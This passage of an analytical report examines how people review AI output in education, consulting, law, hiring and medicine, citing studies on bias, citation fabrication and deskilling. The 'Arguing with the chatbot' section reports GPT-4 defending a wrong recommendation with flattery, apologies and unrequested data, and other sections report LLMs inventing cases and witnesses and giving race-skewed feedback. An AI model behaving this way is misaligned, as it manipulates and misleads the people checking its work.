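Feedback on essays can also change with how the student is described. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four LLMs, including GPT-4o, for comments on 600 essays by eighth-graders, adding a sentence about the student to some requests. For the same essays, the LLMs commented more on correct English and less on evidence and argument when the student was described as Hispanic than when the student was described as White. Students described as Black got more praise and less criticism. Students described as unmotivated got more encouragement, while those described as motivated got more precise suggestions.

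Not all of this is bias, since a teacher who mentions that a pupil is learning English may well want comments on grammar. Tan and colleagues measured the choice of words, not whether pupils wrote worse essays afterwards, and names alone had weaker and less consistent effects than stated race. But a pupil who gets warm praise instead of useful criticism is unlikely to complain, and the comment looks fine to her teacher.

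### Admissions and course advice

Evidence on admissions is even scarcer. Some universities already use AI to read applications. Virginia Tech announced in 2025 that an AI model would replace one of the two people who scored each applicant's short essays. If the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, another person reads the essay. As long as the first person scores the essay without seeing the AI's score, the two judgements stay separate, unlike in the history example, where the rationale was shared.

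A summary of an application is riskier than a score. An admissions officer who reads only an LLM's summary cannot tell that it has left out the applicant's year caring for a parent. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were omissions, but nobody has a comparable count for admissions.

A student who asks a chatbot about courses can check its facts in the university's catalogue, but she can't look up whether its suggestion of nursing over medicine is right for her. Tan and colleagues cite research in which LLMs chose stereotyped learning content according to a student's race, gender, disability or income, so advice about which subjects suit a student could be biased in the same way. A student who asks once would see only her own answer and couldn't compare it with the advice given to students from other backgrounds.

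### The case for using AI anyway

Human marking is unreliable in some subjects. In 2018 Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, estimated that students had about a 96% chance of getting the grade senior examiners would have given them in mathematics, but only a 52% chance in combined English language and literature. Teachers can also mark unfairly. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites a large body of research on racial and gender bias in their marking. An AI that sometimes misjudges essays might still make grades fairer overall.

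The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* presents the industry's case for AI marking. It attributes inconsistent human marking to tiredness and gradual changes in markers' standards. It also describes a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, with responses sent to a person when the system's confidence was low. The association does not describe the questions, which makes the result hard to judge, because 91% agreement would be impressive for essays but ordinary for one-word answers.

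Faster feedback is another benefit. By one estimate cited in the sociology study, marking and feedback take up 40% of teaching time. A comment that arrives while a pupil is still working on an essay can be more useful to her than a better one three weeks later. Tan and colleagues note that early studies of LLM feedback found gains in pupils' motivation and the effort they put into revising.

The strongest result in favour comes from tutoring. In 2024, Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford tested Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what an online tutor could say next when a pupil makes a mistake in maths. The randomised trial involved 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. (The tutors used the AI, so the trial does not show what happens to learning when pupils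 use it themselves.)

Tutors are better placed than markers to use AI advice well. If a suggested hint confuses the pupil, the tutor finds out within a minute and can try something else. A marker gets no such feedback, so the gains from Tutor CoPilot may not carry over to marking.

### What examination regulators permit

In England, exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) bans this because its rules require human judgement in marking, and because bias, errors and a lack of transparency could make the results unfair. It first communicated the ban in September 2023. The ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, because Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, but the regulatory approach has not changed,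 according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice for teachers of deaf children.

Exam boards may use AI to support human markers. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes checking human marking and training new markers as promising uses. Tes' *Exams* reported that the exam board AQA planned in 2024 to test how closely AI marks matched those of senior examiners. If AI checks a mark only after a person has given it, at least the first marker avoids the pull that Goulas and colleagues measured.

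Since 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers in its state tests, and people rescore about a quarter of them. The EU's AI Act classes systems that decide admissions or assess learning as high-risk and places them under a general duty of human oversight.

Appeals are one reason for Ofqual's caution. A student in England can ask for a mark to be reviewed. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that this would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the main marker (Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026)). An LLM can always produce a reason for a mark, but that reason may have little to do with how it arrived at the mark. A reviewer who reads the reason before the essay could be in the same position as the second marker of the history essay.

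Ofqual has not settled how much a person must do for marking to count as human. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) considers what would happen if the rules ever allowed AI to mark first. People could re-mark every answer, re-mark only a sample, or just monitor the overall statistics. She notes that human review could use up the time AI was meant to save.

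NCFE, which awards vocational qualifications, already has strict rules on AI for colleges that mark their own students' work. NCFE's *Using AI with confidence* allows assessors to use AI but requires them to read every submission in full, check the AI's output for errors and bias, and remain accountable for the mark. NCFE accepts that this may reduce the time saved. But it does not require assessors to decide on a mark before seeing the AI's, so an assessor could follow every rule and still start from the suggested mark, as the teachers in Greece did.

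## Reports, court filings and hiring at work

Someone usually checks and signs a consulting report, a legal brief or a shortlist of job applicants. Organisations that draft with AI rely on this person to catch errors. But few reviewers have time to redo the work, so they look for signs of how carefully it was done.

Before LLMs, good prose was one sign that a report could be trusted. A clear 50-page report took days to write, and its author had usually read the material. When a paragraph was muddled, a manager knew to check it more closely. An LLM can produce clear paragraphs on a subject nobody in the office has studied.

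Suppose a manager receives 100 reports, of which 20 contain a serious error. Careless authors tend to write badly, so 15 of the 20 flawed reports are clumsy, along with 16 of the 80 sound ones. The manager has time to read 31 reports closely. She picks the clumsy ones and finds 15 of the 20 errors. Then everyone starts drafting with an LLM, and all 100 reports read equally well. She still reads 31 closely, but she has to pick them at random and finds about six errors.

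### The consulting experiment

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, measured the accuracy and polish of professional work done with AI. They randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) staff to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it.

About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing and marketing a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. Consultants who had done poorly on a preliminary task gained the most, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

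The others had to tell a fictitious company which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case to mislead GPT-4. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4 alone, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 and the overview, 60% did. The two groups with AI finished about 7 and 11 minutes sooner than the group without it, which took about 38 minutes.

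The result first came out as a working paper in September 2023, when Zillman and Murray (2023) reported it for Fortune in *BCG consultants solving business problems with OpenAI’s GPT-4 performed 23% worse*. The published version gives the fall as 19 percentage points instead of 23%, but both figures refer to the same drop, from 84.5% to about 65%.

The researchers also asked other BCG consultants and business students to score each recommendation from 1 to 10 for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, without telling them which brand was right. The table gives approximate scores, calculated by adding the estimated effects of AI to the average scores without it.

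| Consultants had | Score when recommendation was wrong | Score when recommendation was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored higher for coherence than right ones written without it, so a manager who trusted the more coherent reports would have preferred the wrong ones. Among consultants without AI, coherence was a weak guide to correctness, with right answers scoring 0.6 points higher. In the two groups with AI, right answers scored higher in one and lower in the other. These comparisons are rough, because only 105 recommendations were wrong and only about 20 of those came from consultants without AI. The graders also had no instructions to look for mistakes, so the scores don't measure what a determined reviewer would have caught.

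The experiment can't show how often consultants meet a case like this, because it included only one and the researchers chose it to make a 2023 model fail. A current model might well solve it. But the consultants were doing familiar work, were free to ignore GPT-4, and still did worse with it. Most were early in their careers, and more senior staff might have done better.

### Arguing with the chatbot

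In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study in which 72 BCG staff used GPT-4 to choose among a fictitious company's clothing brands and asked it to justify recommendations they doubted. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and others analysed a log of 4,339 prompts.

When the consultants asked for clarification, GPT-4 replied with more statistics supporting its first answer. When they pressed further, it apologised, praised their comments and promised transparency, but kept the same recommendation. It responded to further challenges with a wider mix of calculations, claims to credibility and friendly language. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that some of the added material was data and analysis the consultants had not requested. Each challenge therefore gave them more to check.

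In *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), Stackpole reports that the study included 244 consultants. If the 72 are the ones who tried to validate GPT-4's output, about 70% never tried, which may be a bigger problem than what happened to those who did.

The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the study used an old model and that the task may have had no correct answer. The objection about the task is weak if this was the brand case from the larger experiment, as its description suggests, because 84.5% of the consultants working without AI agreed on the answer. His objection about the model is stronger, because how an LLM responds to a challenge depends on its training, which developers have changed many times since 2023. It is also impossible to tell from the logs how many consultants would have corrected the answer if GPT-4 had replied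 more neutrally.

A model that changed its answer at the first challenge would be no better as a check. If an LLM trained to please its users abandons a right answer as readily as a wrong one, the reviewer can't tell from the change whether the first answer was wrong. Whether the model keeps its answer or changes it, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the conversation.

### Invented cases, books and witnesses

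In 2023 the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real, and ChatGPT answered yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, in a suit against the airline Avianca, without looking up any of the cases it cited. LoDuca told the court that he had read the brief for flow and large grammatical errors, and it passed that check.

The judge fined them and attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, then added the full text of the invented decision, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within days.

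Deloitte Australia had similar trouble with a report on a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The report, which the government published in 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a welfare-law researcher at the University of Sydney, became suspicious because the report credited a law professor there with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

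In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version of its report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. It accepted that some references were wrong but did not say AI had caused the errors. The government department said the recommendations had not changed. Apparently nobody at Deloitte or the department had checked the references against the original sources before the report was published, although both were named on it.

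The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a more serious case, from September 2026. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other papers, expecting "a bulletproof summary". He did not check the summary against the transcript, and his brief included police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. The state's supreme court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000. His client is serving a life sentence, and a public defender has taken over the appeal.

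Sometimes the person who signs a document has had little chance to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers named on a brief in breach of conduct rules over its AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

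People may also use AI output unintentionally. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a case that did not exist. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

These errors were much easier to catch than the one in the brand case, because a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, whereas a consultant had to reread the interviews and rethink the analysis. The lawyers don't seem to have checked the citations, perhaps because the names, courts and dates looked correct, and a full citation normally means that somebody has found the case.

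However, checking that a case exists catches only the simplest errors. UNC Law Library says that courts also find invented quotations from real cases and misstatements of what those cases decided. To catch a misstated ruling, the lawyer has to read the case. The library cites a 2025 article that found false or unsupported output in 17% to 33% of answers from specialist legal research tools, which search real documents before they reply.

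### Too much to read

In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe how AI changes the reviewer's job. People from industry told them in a discussion that a member of staff can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject they know little about. A specialist then needs hours to correct it. By Tate and Yang's account, the author used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and the reviewer 20%, but the reviewer now does more than 80%.

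A person who generated one such report every half hour would finish 15 in a 7.5-hour working day. Checking them at three hours each would take 45 hours, a full day's work for six specialists. A single specialist who had to approve all 15 in one day would have 36 seconds a page.

Nobody would produce reports at that rate all day, but reviewers told Tate and Yang that they sometimes have to "let it go" because they cannot keep up. Experts who leave may be replaced by junior colleagues who trust AI more and approve its work faster. One senior manager at a multinational said he wanted to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months, which could leave each reviewer with even more to check. These are impressions from one discussion, with no measure of how many errors got through.

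Checking time also weakens some claims about how much work AI saves. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than an expert's in just under half of tasks. Margondai and colleagues point out that the common claim that models do such tasks a hundred times faster is based only on the time the model takes to generate output, not the time people spend specifying the task and checking the result. If a report takes an expert two days to write and an LLM 15 minutes, but the expert then needs a day to check it, the firm gets it about twice as fast.

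### Choosing whom to interview

A biased shortlist is even harder for reviewers to notice, since it contains no false statement to look up. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Applicants' race was indicated by their names and membership of student or heritage groups. The researchers had tested the work histories beforehand so that the candidates they compared were about equally qualified.

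Participants saw either no AI recommendations or simulated ones that were balanced, favoured White candidates, or favoured non-White candidates. When the bias was moderate, the researchers copied or reversed the preferences that real language models had shown in résumé screening. When it was severe, the recommendations included every candidate from one group and none from the other.

People chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or the advice was balanced. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the bias matched common American stereotypes or contradicted them, which suggests that they were not just acting on prejudices they already held. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference. People who thought poorly of the recommendations were more likely to resist them, but did not always do so.

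Following the AI is a reasonable way to choose among equally good candidates. No single choice made the employer worse off, so the experiment doesn't show that people would follow an AI that recommended a clearly weaker candidate. The harm appears only across many decisions, as it did with AI-written support plans in schools. Suppose a manager has two White and two Black candidates of equal merit, and an AI recommends two of them. A tool that picked at random would recommend both White candidates one time in six, so seeing this once gives her almost no evidence of bias.

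Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Most employers therefore have a person who could correct a biased tool, but that person would need to see the tool's record over hundreds of applications rather than one shortlist.

*Falling asleep at the wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who later led the consulting study, tested whether better AI makes reviewers less careful. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability from 44 résumés. Some recruiters had a more accurate AI than others. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations more often, and were less accurate than those with the weaker AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

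This experiment is more direct evidence of complacency than the studies of doctors, none of which varied the system's accuracy in this way. But it is only one experiment, it used an older kind of AI, and its result can't hold for a nearly perfect system that people could safely follow every time.

### Few failures or few discoveries

Defenders of AI at work can correctly reply that a few embarrassing reports and briefs are trivial compared with the amount of work people now do with AI, and that people made mistakes before they had it. In the consulting experiment, 15.5% of the consultants without AI chose the wrong brand, and lawyers misquoted cases long before ChatGPT.

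Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions about parties who relied on material that AI had made up. The legal-technology company Vaquill found 2,184 cases in it as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The total had tripled in less than ten months, from about 712 in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). In Britain, a barrister's tracker reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

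UNC Law Library found that about 60% of the American cases in June came from people representing themselves, so most of these cases do not involve a professional who failed to review a draft. If that share still held in October, lawyers accounted for about 600 cases.

Some entries in AI incident trackers may not involve AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a Nebraska brief with two fictitious citations. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked properly but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court did not establish where the citations came from, but a different tracker still listed the case as an AI incident.

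To turn 600 cases into an error rate, we would need to know how many briefs lawyers had prepared with AI, and what share of the bad ones courts discover and write about:

error rate = known cases ÷ (briefs prepared with AI × share of bad briefs exposed)

Nobody has good figures for either. The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Briefs prepared with AI | Error rate if courts expose half of the bad briefs | Error rate if courts expose one in 20 |
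|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 12% |

An error rate of 0.12% might be tolerable, while 12% would be a disaster. The number of known cases is the same for both.

Even a reliable error rate would not show how well lawyers review AI drafts, because a lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it leaves no public trace. If 1,000 drafts contained an invented case and 600 were filed uncorrected, reviewers caught 40% of them. If 100,000 drafts did and the same number were filed uncorrected, reviewers caught more than 99%. Judging review therefore requires knowing how many drafts contained an error before anyone checked them.

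A law firm could measure this by saving its AI drafts, picking some at random, and checking every citation in both the draft and the filed version. A consultancy could do the same with its reports. Researchers could compare AI with ordinary human work by checking random samples of briefs filed in the same courts in 2019 and 2026 and counting the misquoted, misdescribed and invented cases. The difference would also reflect other changes in legal practice, but the samples, unlike the databases, would include briefs in which nobody had noticed an error.

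## Whether relying on AI weakens unaided judgement

A law firm can audit its AI drafts to learn how many errors its lawyers catch this year. The same audit in ten years might show them catching fewer, because lawyers who have relied on AI for that long may be worse at judging a draft themselves.

If a hospital's doctors consult a chatbot about chest pain for several years, a senior doctor who used to ask every such patient about long flights, to check for a blood clot, may stop asking, which is deskilling. A junior doctor who trained with the chatbot may never have formed the habit. Either may also wrongly believe that she would spot a clot without help. Practice might restore the senior doctor's habit, but the junior doctor needs teaching, and neither will ask for help if she overrates herself. A hospital that looked only for falling scores would miss the junior doctor's problem, since she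 had no earlier skill to lose.

Weaker unaided judgement matters for review because people can catch errors only in work they are able to judge. Judging usually takes less skill than doing the work from scratch, but it takes some. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses its title to mean work that people produce with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct alone. In a hospital with a lot of this debt, a doctor may still sign every diagnosis, but her review gives little protection against errors.

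### The colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

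Before they started using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The study's colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly due to luck.

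The results with the AI switched on also raise doubts about deskilling as the sole cause. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In earlier randomised trials, such AI had raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Deskilling alone could explain the low rate only if this AI helped much less than that, so a change in the patients seems likely to have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these matter most for cancer.

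### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

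| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. But the interval around the experienced doctors' result includes a fall of about 5 points, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

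Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish effect might therefore be a temporary lapse of attention that ends when doctors stop using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, provides evidence against even a temporary lapse. One hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, and detection did not decline among the 2,356 matched patients whom doctors examined without AI. But doctors may improve with three years of practice, which could hide a loss. Practice could also have hidden a loss among the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, whose last phase came about 17 months after their first.

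One study found deskilling in colonoscopy and two did not, so the effect is reasonable to suspect but not yet established. The AI in these studies only marked images. A doctor who accepts a chatbot's written diagnosis hands over more of the reasoning and might lose more skill, but no comparable study has tested this.

Relying on AI may harm trainees more than experienced doctors. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less over the screen when AI was on. They worry that trainees will wait for the AI's marks and never learn to search. The Norwegian trial can't settle this, because even its inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

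### The school mathematics trial

The best evidence on failing to learn comes from a randomised trial at a Turkish high school, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, students practised problems and then took an exam without any help.

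During practice, some students had GPT Base, a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with material from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. In the table, the control group's score is set to 100 for both the practice and the exam.

| Students had | Practice | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 100 | 100 |
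| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

Students who used GPT Base did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a great success.

Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. Many asked it for the answer, so they skipped the steps the practice was supposed to teach. A hint leaves the next step to the student, which is probably the main reason GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm. But The Hechinger Report notes that the plain chatbot's mistakes may also have hurt learning, and the teachers' material could have reduced mistakes in GPT Tutor. Because GPT Tutor had both the hints and the teachers' material, the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

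Students who used GPT Tutor had very high practice scores but did no better on the mathematics exam than students who used a textbook. The exam came immediately after practice, so the trial measured what students learned in a session, not the effects of using a chatbot for a year.

### Essays and longer follow-up

A much-publicised 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded electrical brain activity in 54 people writing essays. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions, and most could not quote from the essays they had just written. They also did worse than others when they later wrote without it, but only 18 people came back for that session. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) urged a more conservative reading in a comment on the study. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call the study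 weak evidence, partly because neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity means impairment. Lower brain activity during the task is also to be expected when a chatbot composes the sentences, because the writer has less to do.

Evidence over longer periods is mostly observational. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could easily do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. This fits the Turkish result and covers a much longer period, but it is weaker evidence that AI was the cause, since students' lives changed in other ways over that decade.

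### Overestimating one's own performance

Bastani and colleagues report that students in the Turkish trial did not notice the damage. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

Adults misjudge their results too. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues let 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people normally do without it, but overestimated their own scores by four. Participants who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. (People often overrate themselves on such tests without AI, so it may not account for all four points.)

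Programmers made a similar mistake about their speed. In 2025 the research organisation METR timed 16 experienced developers on 246 real tasks and allowed AI on a random selection of them. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but developers may still misjudge how AI affects their speed.

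Only the Turkish students judged how well they could do without AI, which is the judgement a reviewer needs. The other results concern work done with AI's help. Experience alone does not seem to solve the problem, since *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) found that students who were further into their studies or had used AI more did not automatically use it responsibly.

### The knowledge-collapse model

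If many people learn less, they may also leave less for others to learn from. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this possibility mathematically. The paper is a theory about what would happen under certain assumptions, though some accounts online treated it as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge.

In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as what causes blood clots, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's flight and contraceptive pill. Case knowledge is useless without general knowledge to interpret it. When a person works on a problem, she learns about her own case and also adds a little to general knowledge, but she considers only the benefit to her own case when deciding how hard to work. AI gives her advice about the case but adds nothing to general knowledge, which gradually goes out of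 date as diseases and treatments change.

Better AI advice leaves her with less reason to study the case, so she adds less to general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge then changes as follows:

1 ÷ next stock = 1 ÷ (current stock + new contributions) + drift

The stock measures how precise shared knowledge is, and drift measures how fast the world changes. If drift is 0.25, contributions of 2 in each period keep the stock at 2, because 1 ÷ (2 + 2) + 0.25 = 0.5, and 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If AI halves the contributions to 1, the stock falls towards 1.56. It then falls below that level, because a person with less general knowledge gains less from studying her own case and so studies even less.

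Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) presents a model in which this loop has a tipping point when effort responds strongly enough to its reward. If general knowledge is below that point, it falls to zero. Above a certain level of AI accuracy, knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. People's welfare therefore rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point, then falls. The policy that follows is a temporary ban on such AI if knowledge is already too low, then a permanent cap on its accuracy. In the model, pooling human knowledge better, for instance through public forums, always helps.

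The tipping point requires people to be very sensitive to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues set the cost of effort e at e^α ÷ α, and the tipping point exists only if α is below 1.25. Near it, effort is proportional to the reward raised to the power 1 ÷ (α − 1), which is more than 4. A 10% fall in the reward for studying would therefore have to cut studying by more than a third. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured this sensitivity, and doctors who must pass exams to practise would presumably respond less. If effort is less responsive, better AI still shrinks general knowledge, but gradually.

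The other assumptions are also open to challenge. A patient who knows no medicine can still benefit from a chatbot that tells her to go to hospital. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so no older people remain to pass on what they know. AI can also add to general knowledge in fields such as mathematics, where software can check its results. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of the model, where knowledge can still fall a long way but not to zero.

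The evidence for the mechanism is suggestive at best. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi say this fits the model, but that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they find.

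### The calculator argument

People have given up skills before without serious harm. Few adults now do long division in their heads, for example, and few mind. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary lessons mostly kept their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to medicine in another of the letters headed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They call the Polish result "skill reallocation" and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps can take more care inspecting hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. On this view, worse results without AI are a problem only if hospitals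 neglect the skills that doctors need when the AI fails.

AI can also build skills. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 experiment with 274 people, in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, against 1.85% for those with no help. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a later experiment in which students with an AI tutor scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in exams when software chose the order of their problems to suit them. Both groups had the tutor, so the result shows the benefit of a better tutor design but does not compare AI with ordinary teaching.

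A lost skill also matters little if the tool is nearly always there. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, in which detection rose by 4 percentage points at the American veterans' hospitals that received AI. Suppose AI adds 4 points whenever it is on, and detection by doctors who are used to it falls by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. Patients then gain overall if AI is on for more than 60% of examinations, and detection rises by 3 points if it is on for 90%.

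This argument is sound for tools that need no checking, but much weaker for fluent advice that a person is supposed to check. A working calculator gets sums right, and if someone presses the wrong key, the answer is often absurd enough to notice. A chatbot's wrong answer usually looks sensible. When the chatbot is wrong, a doctor using it depends on her own judgement as much as she would in a power cut, but nothing warns her that she needs it.

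Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches half of its 50 errors without changing any right answers. If her ability to catch errors falls by a fifth, about the relative fall in the Polish study, 30 errors get through instead of 25. Patients suffer 20% more errors, even though the AI is as accurate as before and always available. A hospital could accept the loss of her skill if it had shown that the AI was safe without her, but not while it still cites her review as the reason the system is safe.

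Autopilots are a more worrying comparison than calculators. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors cite research on airline pilots whose manual flying had worsened with heavy automation. Those pilots had once learned to fly by hand, but a doctor who has used a chatbot since medical school may have no earlier skill to recover. The studies of experienced endoscopists did not examine doctors like her.

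## Which safeguards restore scrutiny

Rebuilding a doctor's unaided skill can take years, so hospitals and software makers also look for quicker ways to make doctors examine AI advice before they accept it. They can flag doubtful answers, show sources beside the answers, require doctors to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, or train them to use the system.

Any of these can reduce over-reliance simply by making people trust the AI less. If a hospital told its doctors to ignore the chatbot and they obeyed, over-reliance would disappear, but so would the benefit of every right answer. The break-even rule for review gives a way to test for this. As before, a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and q is the share of its right answers that she spoils. If a safeguard raises c by Δc and q by Δq, then

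change in accuracy = (1 − a)Δc − aΔq

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a safeguard lets the reviewer correct 20 more of every 100 wrong answers. Accuracy rises by one percentage point. That gain disappears if the reviewer also changes just over one more of every 100 right answers to a wrong one.

### A traffic light for each case

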